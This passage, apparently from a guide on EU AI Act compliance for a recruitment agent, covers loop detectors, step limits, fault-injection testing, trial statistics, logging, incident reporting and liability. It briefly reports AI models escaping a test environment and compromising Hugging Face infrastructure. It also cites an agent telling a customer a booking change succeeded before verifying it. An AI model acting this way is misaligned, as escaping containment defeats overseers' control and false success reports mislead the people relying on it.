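The firm needs several measures, because a detector can catch every loop and still do harm by stopping healthy runs or leaving applications unfinished. The thresholds in this table are examples, not legal requirements.

| Measure | Calculation | Example threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of loops caught | Loops the detector stops before the hard limit / all looping runs | At least 90% for each type of fault |
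| Steps and cost before the stop | Use between the first unnecessary step and the stop | At most 15 steps in 95% of loops |
| Overshoot | Use at the final stop − the limit | No extra steps, and at most one response's tokens |
| False stops | Healthy runs the detector stops / all healthy runs | At most 0.3% |
| Safe state reached | Stopped runs that meet every safe-state condition / all stopped runs | At least 99.9% |

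For the recruitment agent, a stopped run is in a safe state if the score is out of the ranking, the reply is in the outbox, a recruiter has the case, and nothing the run started is still active. The firm should also record how long it takes to reach that state.

To calculate the first and fourth measures, people have to label which runs were looping. They should do this without seeing the detector's result, because an alarm could influence their judgement. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) used this kind of blind labelling to test a detector of repeated text within a model's output. On 81 labelled outputs, 87.8% of the detector's alarms were real, and it found 81.8% of the loops.

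The firm must also define when an alarm counts as catching a loop. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) counts a detection as early only if the alarm comes before the loop begins. This is stricter than necessary for the recruitment agent, since a few wasted steps do little harm. But two detectors can be compared only if their developers used the same definition.

A record of alarms from ordinary use is a poor substitute for a test, partly because it leaves out every loop that raised no alarm. *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes genetic data, with a detector that prompts it to stop when it repeats an identical tool call. The detector fired 14 times and ended the loop in 12 cases, while the other two runs reached the limit of 200 calls. With only 14 alarms, the true rate of ending loops could plausibly be anywhere between 57% and 98%. The processing step still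 failed in 4 of the 12 cases where the loop ended.

### A fault-injection programme for the recruitment agent

In the earlier example, only about 0.5% of the recruitment agent's runs loop, so waiting for loops to occur would take too long. Testers can instead use fault injection, which means causing errors deliberately to see how the system responds. The usual method is to put a small program between the agent and its tools. In *ReliabilityBench* (2026), this program randomly selects a fault or none before each tool call. It then returns an error message, alters the tool's real response, or passes the response on unchanged.

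The hazard table lists what could go wrong. Nannini and colleagues list the systems that recruitment agents typically connect to: applicant-tracking software, calendars, email and internal HR databases. The firm can test faults in each system using invented applicants and a test mail server that doesn't deliver messages.

| Fault | How to inject it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tool | The database returns an error to every query | The detector stops the run, and a recruiter gets the case |
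| Malformed result | The diploma reader returns half a record or text where a number belongs | The agent retries once or twice, then marks the fact as unresolved |
| Contradictory instructions | One rule requires a degree check before scoring, and another forbids contact with the checking service | The run ends with a referral instead of alternating between the rules |
| Slow service | Each search takes 50 seconds, just under its timeout | The time limit ends the run before the delay harms the applicant |
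| Two agents waiting on each other | The scorer waits for the reviewer's approval, and the reviewer waits for the final score | A clock outside both agents ends the wait |

If two agents are waiting on each other, neither takes a step or uses a token. This would not trigger a step limit, a spending limit or a repetition detector, so it is a good test of whether the time limit works independently.

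The firm should vary how long each fault lasts, because the correct response depends on the duration. If the database fails once, the agent should retry and finish, and stopping it would be a false stop. If the database stays down, the run should end. A database that repeatedly fails twice and then works once can defeat a detector that waits for three failures in a row. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes an injector with this kind of setting, which injects a fault into the first matching call and then follows a chosen pattern for later ones.

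The fault rate also needs to be chosen carefully. If each tool call has a 20% chance of failing, a run with 12 calls has a 93% chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.8¹²). A rate that high is useful for stress testing but reveals little about normal operation. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) therefore varies the rate from 0 to 50% and uses the same random seeds for each method it compares.

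The firm should run the same tests with the detector on and off to find out what it contributes. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) offers a tool for this that records a run's tool responses, replays the run with one of 12 types of fault, and lets the developer repeat the replay with a safeguard switched on. Once the agent departs from the recorded path, its later calls go to the real tools, so the two runs are not identical throughout.

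Suppose 400 of 1,000 faulted runs reach the hard limit with the detector off, and only 20 do with it on. The detector appears to prevent 95% of these cases. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends a more cautious estimate, which divides the upper bound on the share of runs reaching the limit with the control on by the lower bound with it off. Here, 2.9% divided by 37.5% is about 8%, so the firm can claim a reduction of at least 92%. The firm should not count the other 600 runs as catches, because they ended on their own with the detector off.

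### What experiments with faults and repeated runs have found

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested two open models in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks. They based their faults on problems that developers had reported in 1,774 open-source projects. Each combination of model, framework and task ran three times without the fault-injection software, three times with the software but no faults, and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs.

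With faults, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Most runs still ended by themselves, and only 30 of the 450 faulted runs failed to complete. Almost all of the larger model's 20 incomplete runs hit the time limit of 3,000 seconds, not the turn limit. A provider that had tested only its turn limit would not have tested the time limit, which mattered most here.

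In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) looked more closely at repetition. Six models worked on 24 tasks across 1,920 trials of at most 15 tool calls each. Each faulted trial had a single fault, after which calls worked normally.

| Fault | Same tool three or more times in a row | Identical call three or more times in a row | Reached the 15-call limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not measured | Not measured | 23.2% |
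| Timeout | 21.4% | 1.1% | 24.8% |
| Missing tool | 12.5% | 1.1% | 29.3% |
| Renamed parameter | 17.6% | 1.8% | 31.7% |
| Plausible but wrong value | 22.2% | 0.8% | 25.9% |

A detector that looks for three identical calls would have fired in fewer than 2% of these faulted trials. Most of the other repetitions were retries with changed arguments, and some of those were probably useful, so the low rate isn't necessarily a defect. The last column also shows why a test needs runs without faults. The limit was reached in 31.7% of trials with a renamed parameter, but also in 23.2% of trials with no fault. Since each fault occurred only once, the experiment does not show what these agents would do during a long outage.

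The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but did so for a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. Testing only with error messages would therefore overstate how often an agent recognises problems.

Both experiments had trials in which the planned fault never occurred. In Kraishan's, the missing tool took effect in only 71% of its trials and the renamed parameter in 74%, because some agents never called the affected tool. Iannillo and colleagues found that the fault was absent from 55 of the 450 runs meant to include one, and excluding those runs changed the measured drop in the score from 60% to 67%. If the recruitment agent doesn't use the database during a test, that run is not evidence that the agent can cope with a database failure.

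Even when the fault occurs, it may not test what the provider intended. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected false information into 1,191 customer-service runs. In one type of fault, the tool falsely reported that it had changed a flight booking. The agent could discover this by rereading the booking, but in some runs it did so only after telling the customer that the change had succeeded.

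In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence contradicting that information appeared at some point. In 17 of these runs, the evidence appeared before the agent first used the information, so only they can show that an agent ignored evidence it already had. In the other 27, the evidence appeared afterwards. The same applies to loops. The flight-booking agent described earlier never received an explanation of the error, so its repeated requests did not show that it ignores explanations.

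Repeated runs of the same task also vary when nobody injects a fault. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 commercial models five times on each of 191 tasks. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because the score measures predictability, not quality. An agent that succeeds in four of the five scores only 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models, and the tokens and computing used for the same task varied widely between runs. An application that takes 12 steps today could take 52 tomorrow, so the firm should run each test application several times.

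In the same study, faults with a probability of 20% barely reduced most models' accuracy. Iannillo and colleagues measured a large fall, but they used two smaller open models, scored the quality of the answers, and injected faults that mostly persisted until the end of the run. The provider can't rely on a figure for fault tolerance from either study, because the results depend so much on the faults and the agent.

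### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that a looping run escapes all controls with probability *p*, and that the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials all end properly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works well for large *n*, and the exact formula gives these bounds:

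| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A control that fails 95% of the time could still pass a single demonstration. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 loops escape, the firm needs 2,995 trials without an escape.

If one trial fails, the firm needs about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim, and about 6,300 if two fail. For a weaker claim, a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026) gives 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

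The firm has to choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose it plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure, and then adds 1,745 more in the hope of passing at 4,740. This gives it two chances to pass, so a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the firm repairs the fault after a failure, the system has changed and the count should start again.

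Each trial also has to be a run in which the agent loops. If 0.5% of runs loop, 2,995 ordinary applications would produce only about 15 loops. Even if the controls contained all 15, the upper bound on the escape rate would still be 18%. Collecting 2,995 natural loops would take about 599,000 applications, or six years of the agent's work, so the firm has to inject faults.

With these results, the firm can estimate what remains. If 0.5% of 100,000 runs loop, there are 500 loops a year. If at most 0.1% of those escape, the firm should expect at most

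100,000 × 0.005 × 0.001 = 0.5 uncontained runs a year

or one every two years. If a new model triples the looping rate, the figure rises to 1.5 a year, even though the controls work exactly as well as before.

The detector needs fewer trials than this because its threshold is lower. If it catches 475 of 500 injected loops, the observed rate is 95% and the lower bound is about 93%, which is above the 90% threshold. But the threshold applies to each type of fault separately. If the firm injects only 50 loops of one type and the detector catches 47, the lower bound is about 85%, so the firm has not shown that the detector meets the threshold for that type.

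Measuring the rate of false stops requires healthy runs. If the detector stops 20 of 10,000 healthy runs, the observed rate is 0.2% and the upper bound is about 0.29%, just under the 0.3% threshold.

### When the figures are misleading

These calculations assume that the test faults resemble real ones. If a detector catches 99% of loops caused by database failures and 60% of those caused by the agent wandering, it will catch about 95% overall in a test where 90% of the loops come from database failures. If the two causes are equally common in real use, it will catch only about 80%. Running more trials with the same mix would make the 95% estimate more precise but would not correct for this difference.

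Iannillo and colleagues tried to avoid this by copying the mix of faults in developers' reports, but people are more likely to report persistent, reproducible problems. As a result, 91% of the faults in their mix were permanent. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were short or irregular, too few to support any conclusion about such faults. Iannillo and colleagues describe their mix as a stress test, not a certification tool. A provider can use it to find weaknesses but should report results for each fault separately, so that an assessor can recalculate the total for a different mix.

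The trials may also be less independent than they look. Running one database failure 3,000 times mostly shows that the agent can handle that failure. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 30 scenarios, 100 runs of each and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 trials count as only about 275 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Khan raises this problem about his own experiments. Repeated runs with the model's randomness turned off were almost identical, so he relies instead on 160 runs at varied settings.

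Controls can also fail together. Suppose there are 500 loops a year, the detector misses 5% of them, and the hard limit fails in 0.1%. If the two failures are independent, both occur in 0.005% of loops, or 0.025 a year. But if the limit fails only when the detector does, both fail in 0.1% of loops, or 0.5 a year, which is 20 times as high. *R-BED* recommends using the higher figure unless there is evidence of independence. In general, the probability that two controls both fail is at most the smaller of their individual failure probabilities.

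Two controls can easily end up sharing a cause of failure by accident. If the detector and the step counter read the same log, a crash in the logging service could leave the detector with nothing to compare and the counter stuck at its last value. The firm should test this by crashing the logging service in the middle of a loop. A time limit that runs on a separate machine and doesn't need the log would still end the run.

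### How cut-off runs change the declared accuracy

Article 15(3) sets no rule for how the accuracy declaration should treat runs that a limit cuts off. The provider can leave them out, count them as errors or report them separately, and the choice changes the declared accuracy.

With the 60-step limit from the earlier example, 800 of 100,000 runs end without a final score. If 95% of the other 99,200 scores are correct, accuracy is 95% among completed runs and 94.2% among all applications. The difference is small here, but it can be large for one group. The 40-step limit cuts off 12% of legitimate runs for applicants with foreign qualifications. If accuracy among completed runs is again 95%, only 83.6% of these applicants get a correct score from the agent, compared with 94.6% of everyone else.

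Leaving out cut-off runs makes the agent look better than it is, as noted earlier, but counting every one as an error can make it look worse. In six cases that Guo and colleagues recorded, the agent used up its 200 calls after it had already finished the work. Their program checked the files on disk and changed these results to successes. A cut-off run of the recruitment agent could likewise count as a success if the agent had saved a final score and sent a reply before it reached the limit. The check must be thorough, though. In a broader test with injected faults, the file check by Guo and colleagues caught only 39 of 87 faults, because it mostly confirmed that files existed and had the right structure.

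A referral to a recruiter is neither a correct score nor a wrong one, so the declaration is clearest if it reports referrals separately from accuracy. The firm could state that the agent finishes scoring 99.2% of applications, that 95% of those scores are correct, and that recruiters handle the remaining 0.8% of applications, and give the same figures for each relevant group. An employer can then work out how many cases its own staff will have to finish. Research papers can also report incomplete runs separately. Iannillo and colleagues gave incomplete runs a score of zero in their main analysis, where the score fell by 60%, and also reported that it fell by 57% when they counted only completed runs.

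### Weak and strong evidence

| Claim | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No run exceeds 60 steps | A screenshot of the setting | A log of the released version refusing step 61 on every path in the code review |
| Sub-agents share one budget | A statement that the framework supports limits | A forced race with one attempt left, in which only one call goes out |
| The detector catches loops | One successful demonstration | Results for each fault, including misses, with the detector on and off |
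| Stopped runs are safe | A message that the process ended | Mail-server and ranking records for every stopped run |
| Escapes are rare | A month without complaints | Enough varied looping trials for the threshold, with the number fixed beforehand |

A screenshot records a setting in one place at one moment. The LangGraph developer who set a limit of 100 but got an error at 25 could have taken a genuine screenshot showing 100, even though that limit was not the one applied.

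An assessor can also ask the firm to run a fault that is not on its list, such as a calendar that returns last year's dates or a job queue that restarts while three sub-agents are working. This takes minutes if the firm has built the injection software, and it helps check whether the firm tuned its detector to the faults it expected.

Test results apply only to the version the firm tested. After a change of model, the firm can repeat the hard-limit tests with little effort, because these tests use a script in place of the model. It must also recalibrate the detector and test it again on new looping and healthy runs.

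## Documenting the controls and monitoring them in use

The Act requires a provider to record its evidence in a technical file for the authorities and in instructions for the deployer, and to build a system that logs events as it runs. After release, the provider must keep checking that this evidence still applies to the agent people are using.

### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up the technical file before release and keep it up to date. The file must show that the system meets the high-risk requirements. Annex IV, which lists the file's minimum contents, doesn't mention step limits or loops, but several of its items cover them.

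| Item in Annex IV | What the recruitment agent's file could contain |
|---|---|
| Design of the system | Every path that can call the model or a tool, and the limit that covers it |
| Risk management | The hazard table, and the reasons for choosing 60 steps over 40 or 80 |
| Test methods, metrics and signed, dated reports | Results for each fault, including misses, and the date on which the firm set its thresholds |
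| Planned changes | The range of limits the firm has tested, and its procedure for adopting a new model |
| Changes since release | Each new model, tool or limit, with the tests the firm repeated |
| Monitoring plan | Indicators, alert levels and the people who respond |

The file should include the reasoning behind a limit such as "60 steps", because an authority that sees only the number cannot tell whether the firm calculated it or copied a framework's default.

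Smaller firms may present the same items on a simplified form. The European Parliament and Council extended this option in 2026 to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. The form shortens the paperwork without lowering the level of protection.

### Instructions for the employer

Article 15(3) requires the instructions to declare only accuracy, but Article 13 goes further. The provider must also state the level of robustness it has tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. For the recruitment agent, these include a database failure and an unfamiliar university. A paragraph of the instructions could read as follows, with invented figures:

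> The agent stops after 60 steps, or earlier if it is no longer making progress. In our tests it finished scoring 99.2% of applications, and 95% of those scores were correct. Your recruiters must score the other 0.8%, about two a day if you receive 274 applications daily. The agent stops before finishing more often on applications with foreign qualifications (2.4%, compared with 0.7% of others). Unfinished applications appear under "Needs review" and are not ranked. Do not complete a shortlist until you have dealt with all of them. If seven or more runs stop before finishing in one day, check the applicant database and contact us.

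The employer can use these figures to plan staff time and notice when something has changed. A statement such as "The agent may occasionally fail to complete a task" would be true but would not help with either.

The instructions should also list the settings the employer may change. The firm can safely offer a setting if it has tested that setting's whole range.

| The employer may | The employer may not |
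|---|---|
| Set the step limit anywhere from 60 to 80 | Set it outside that range |
| Choose who receives stopped applications | Have the program reject them automatically |
| Pause one run, one vacancy or the whole agent | Switch off the loop detector or the shared budget |
| Require approval for more of the replies | Connect a new tool or another model |

The range for the step limit needs a minimum as well as a maximum, because a 40-step limit would cut off 12% of applicants with foreign qualifications in the earlier example. The program should enforce both bounds.

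### What Article 26 asks of the employer

As a deployer, the employer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the agent and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the agent endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority.

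Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. A city council that used the recruitment agent would have to do this, but a private employer hiring for itself generally would not. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. The council could use the assessment to set out what happens to applicants whose runs stop early.

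### A log entry for a stopped run

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, recommends recording what the agent requested, what actually happened, and which versions of the model and policy were active. For the earlier run about Norvale University, the entry could look like this:

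| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | R-48213, application A-20771 |
| Versions | Agent 2.3, model 7.1, limits file 14 |
| Time | 6 December 2027, 09:14:05 to 09:16:41 |
| Reason for the stop | No new fact in steps 2–9; five of six facts found |
| Use | 9 of 60 steps; 72,000 of 2,000,000 input tokens |
| Earlier responses | Step 4: prompt to try another source. Step 8: block on further searches |
| Last request and result | Search for "Norvale University engineering degree"; the program refused it |
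| Outside effects | No email sent, according to the mail server; no jobs waiting or sub-agents running |
| Safe state | Score out of the ranking and reply in the outbox at 09:16:43 |
| Handed to | Recruiters' queue; vacancy closes on 20 December |

Ordinary code should write the log entry, because an agent's own account of what it did is unreliable. Recording the versions lets the firm compare how often runs stop before and after an update. The application number lets a recruiter find the case without the applicant's name appearing in every log.

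Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and providers must keep the technical file for ten years. If the employer hosts the agent, the firm may not have the logs, so its contract with the employer should give it access to the records it needs for monitoring.

### Who checks the evidence

For most systems on the Annex III list, including the recruitment agent, the provider assesses its own system. The provider checks its quality management and the technical file, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in the EU database.

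Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may currently need assessment by an outside body, and their providers can avoid this if they fully apply harmonised standards. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the product's safety law determines whether an outside body takes part.

Self-assessment is cheap and quick, but the firm that chose the limit also decides whether it is good enough. A firm can reduce this conflict of interest by giving the review to someone who did not build the agent and has the power to delay its release.

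Market surveillance authorities can later check the result by demanding the technical file and, under stricter conditions, the source code. Under the 2026 amendments, bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents through these authorities. An equality body investigating complaints from applicants with foreign diplomas could therefore see how often the runs processing their applications stopped.

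The AI Office supervises agents whose provider also makes the underlying model. It can inspect business premises and order a firm to preserve data or explain its system. A national authority that suspects such a firm of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office then has four months to say whether it will.

### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use it to check that the system still complies. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the recruitment agent's deadline. The firm can choose its indicators before then. The expected values below are invented.

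| Indicator | Expected value | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Runs stopped early | 0.8% | A failing tool, an attack or a change in the model |
| The same for applicants with foreign qualifications | 2.4% | A gap in the database that affects one group |
| Steps in a typical completed run | 12 | Wandering, or a tool that makes runs longer |
| Detector alarms that a reviewer confirms | 67% | The detector needs recalibrating |
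| Time until a recruiter deals with a stopped run | One working day | Too few recruiters |
| Difference between the firm's token count and the model company's bill | Under 1% | A faulty counter, and so a faulty limit |

The alert level has to allow for chance variation in the number of runs stopped each day. At a stop rate of 0.8%, an average of 2.2 runs stop each day. If the stops are independent, seven or more will occur on about 0.7% of days, so an alert set at seven would cause about three false alarms a year. If a new model tripled the number of stuck runs from 500 to 1,500 a year, about 4.9 runs would stop each day, and the alert would have an 84% chance of going off within a week.

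The firm should also investigate an unusually low number of stopped runs. Five days should produce about 11, and the chance of none is under 1 in 50,000. If the log shows none over that period, the counter or the log has probably failed.

Stopped runs do not include loops that end by themselves before the limit, or long searches that the detector misses. The firm can look for these by reading the longest 1% of runs, about 83 a month. Applicants with foreign qualifications are a small group, about 14 a day, so monthly figures for them are more informative than daily ones.

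### When a runaway run becomes a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A stuck run that only costs the software firm $500 is not a serious incident, and neither is a delayed application that a recruiter handles in time. If applicants with foreign diplomas repeatedly missed vacancies because the runs processing their applications got stuck, that could breach EU law against discrimination, for example on grounds of ethnic origin. The firm would probably have to report it, even if each run had stopped as designed.

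Article 73 of the AI Act generally requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes that a causal link to its system is at least reasonably likely, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

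The 15 days can also start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the employer notices a problem and waits 12 days before telling the firm, the firm may have only three days left. The contract should therefore require the employer to report such problems to the firm within a day or so.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The provider should therefore stop the agent, save its logs, settings and memory, and inform the authorities before it tries a repair. Engineers who immediately delete the note that caused a loop might destroy evidence.

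Providers normally report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. Providers supervised by the AI Office report to that office instead, and it passes the information on. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offers a form that firms can practise with. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, so a provider should check for a newer version.

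Article 73 has formally applied since that date, because the 2026 amendments did not postpone it. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there are probably no incidents to report under Article 73 yet.

Makers of the most capable models have separate reporting duties. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. According to Uuk, the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. The provider of a high-risk agent should be able to answer similar questions about its own incidents.

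### Changes that require a new assessment

A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment. A change after release is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

| Change to the recruitment agent | Tests to repeat | Substantial modification? |
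|---|---|---|
| Step limit raised from 60 to 70 | None, if the tests covered 60 to 80 | No |
| Step limit raised from 60 to 500 | Delays, costs and safe stops | Probably |
| New version of the model | Accuracy, detector and false stops; a quick check of the hard limits | Depends on the plan and the results |
| New tool that emails former employers | Fault tests and caps on irreversible actions | Probably |
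| Use for deciding promotions | All of them | Yes, because the purpose changes |

The new model is the hardest case, because "affects compliance" could mean either that the system no longer complies or that the earlier evidence of compliance no longer holds. The second reading seems better. Under the first, a system would need a new assessment only if it had stopped complying, which the firm would have to assess the system to find out.

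The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product law, gives a more concrete test. According to Nannini and colleagues, a software update substantially modifies a product if it meets three conditions: it changes the product's functions or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, it creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service. A model change that triples the number of stuck runs could meet all three, even if the hard limit still works.

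The firm can avoid much of this uncertainty by planning for new models in its technical file. The plan could set out the tests a new version must take and the results it must achieve, such as no more than 1% of runs stopped early. The firm would keep the old version until the new one passed. This works only if the model company lets customers stay on a fixed version and gives notice before withdrawing it.

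An employer that removes the step limit makes a change the firm did not plan for and weakens the agent's protection against faults. This is probably a substantial modification, so the employer would become the provider.

### Can an agent whose behaviour drifts comply?

An agent's behaviour can also change without an update. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms:

- **Anticipated adaptation**, such as choosing between documented tools, is not a substantial modification if the provider has tested and recorded it.
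- **Continued learning**, in which the model itself changes during use, may be one if the assessment did not cover it.
- **Emergent drift** includes new ways of combining tools and gradual changes caused by stored memory. It fits the law poorly because nobody makes a change at a particular moment.

They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently" comply because a provider must show that its system stays within the limits it assessed. A provider that cannot detect when behaviour leaves those limits cannot show that accuracy, robustness, oversight, logging and monitoring remain adequate.

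The word "currently" is legally wrong because lawmakers have postponed the high-risk requirements since Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026.

Once the requirements apply, the argument will be convincing for only some claims. The firm can show that no run exceeds 60 steps, however much the agent's behaviour drifts, because ordinary code enforces the limit. It cannot show in the same way that 95% of the scores are still correct. An agent could begin to mark down graduates of one university while every run still ended in 12 steps. The detector's catch rate for loops can also change, because the detector relies on patterns in earlier runs.

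Much therefore depends on how many agents drift in ways that really cannot be traced. If the recruitment agent uses a fixed model and fixed tools and keeps no memory between runs, it cannot accumulate changes of its own. Its results can still change when the applicants or the database change, but the firm can detect this by having recruiters rescore a sample of applications each month. An agent that writes its own notes and reads them in later runs is harder to monitor, and one that shares those notes with other agents is harder still.

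Nannini and colleagues also describe the minimum monitoring they consider necessary. The provider saves versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, compares its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassesses the system when the difference exceeds a threshold. It also needs a written procedure for deciding whether a change is a substantial modification. A provider that does this well can trace much of the drift, and one that cannot monitor an agent's memory can remove that memory. However, Nannini and colleagues say that validated methods for evaluating multi-agent systems barely exist, so the conclusion may hold for those systems for some time.

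### Corrective action and fines

A provider that has reason to think its system does not comply must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and inform deployers. For the recruitment agent, the quickest correction may be to return to the previous model version or pause new runs. An authority can also order corrective action and, if the provider does not take it, restrict or withdraw the system.

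Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its obligations, including the duty to ensure compliance with Article 15, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two, a rule the 2026 amendments extended to small mid-caps. The maximum is €600,000 for the software firm if its turnover is €20 million, and €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion.

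A firm that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can face a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A firm that reported only its detector's successes could therefore be fined even if the agent complied. Since the 2026 amendments, firms can also be fined for failing to cooperate with a customer that has become the provider. The AI Office can add daily penalties when a firm under its supervision ignores an order.

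### Civil liability

The revised Product Liability Directive covers software that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove the damage, a defect and the causal link between them, but not negligence. The directive applies whether or not an agent is high-risk, so a consumer whose coding agent got stuck in a loop and destroyed family photos could have a claim even though Article 15 did not apply to the agent.

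Article 15 can make a claim easier to prove. Nannini and colleagues call a breach of its accuracy requirement strong evidence of a defect. The directive goes further by requiring courts to presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage that occurred, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used professionally, even in part. It also does not compensate for purely financial loss or discrimination. It therefore seems not to cover the client in Nannini and colleagues' example who loses money because of a financial agent's outdated information, or the $50,000 cloud bill from the accounting agent. An applicant who lost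 the chance of a job would normally have to rely on discrimination or data protection law instead. The family of someone who died while an emergency-call agent kept searching for an address could use the directive.

Claimants generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. The log of a stopped run could show that the agent handed the case to a person within minutes, but a firm that deletes its logs after six months may no longer have it. Where data protection law allows, the firm should keep log entries for stopped runs longer than the legal minimum, with as little personal data as possible.
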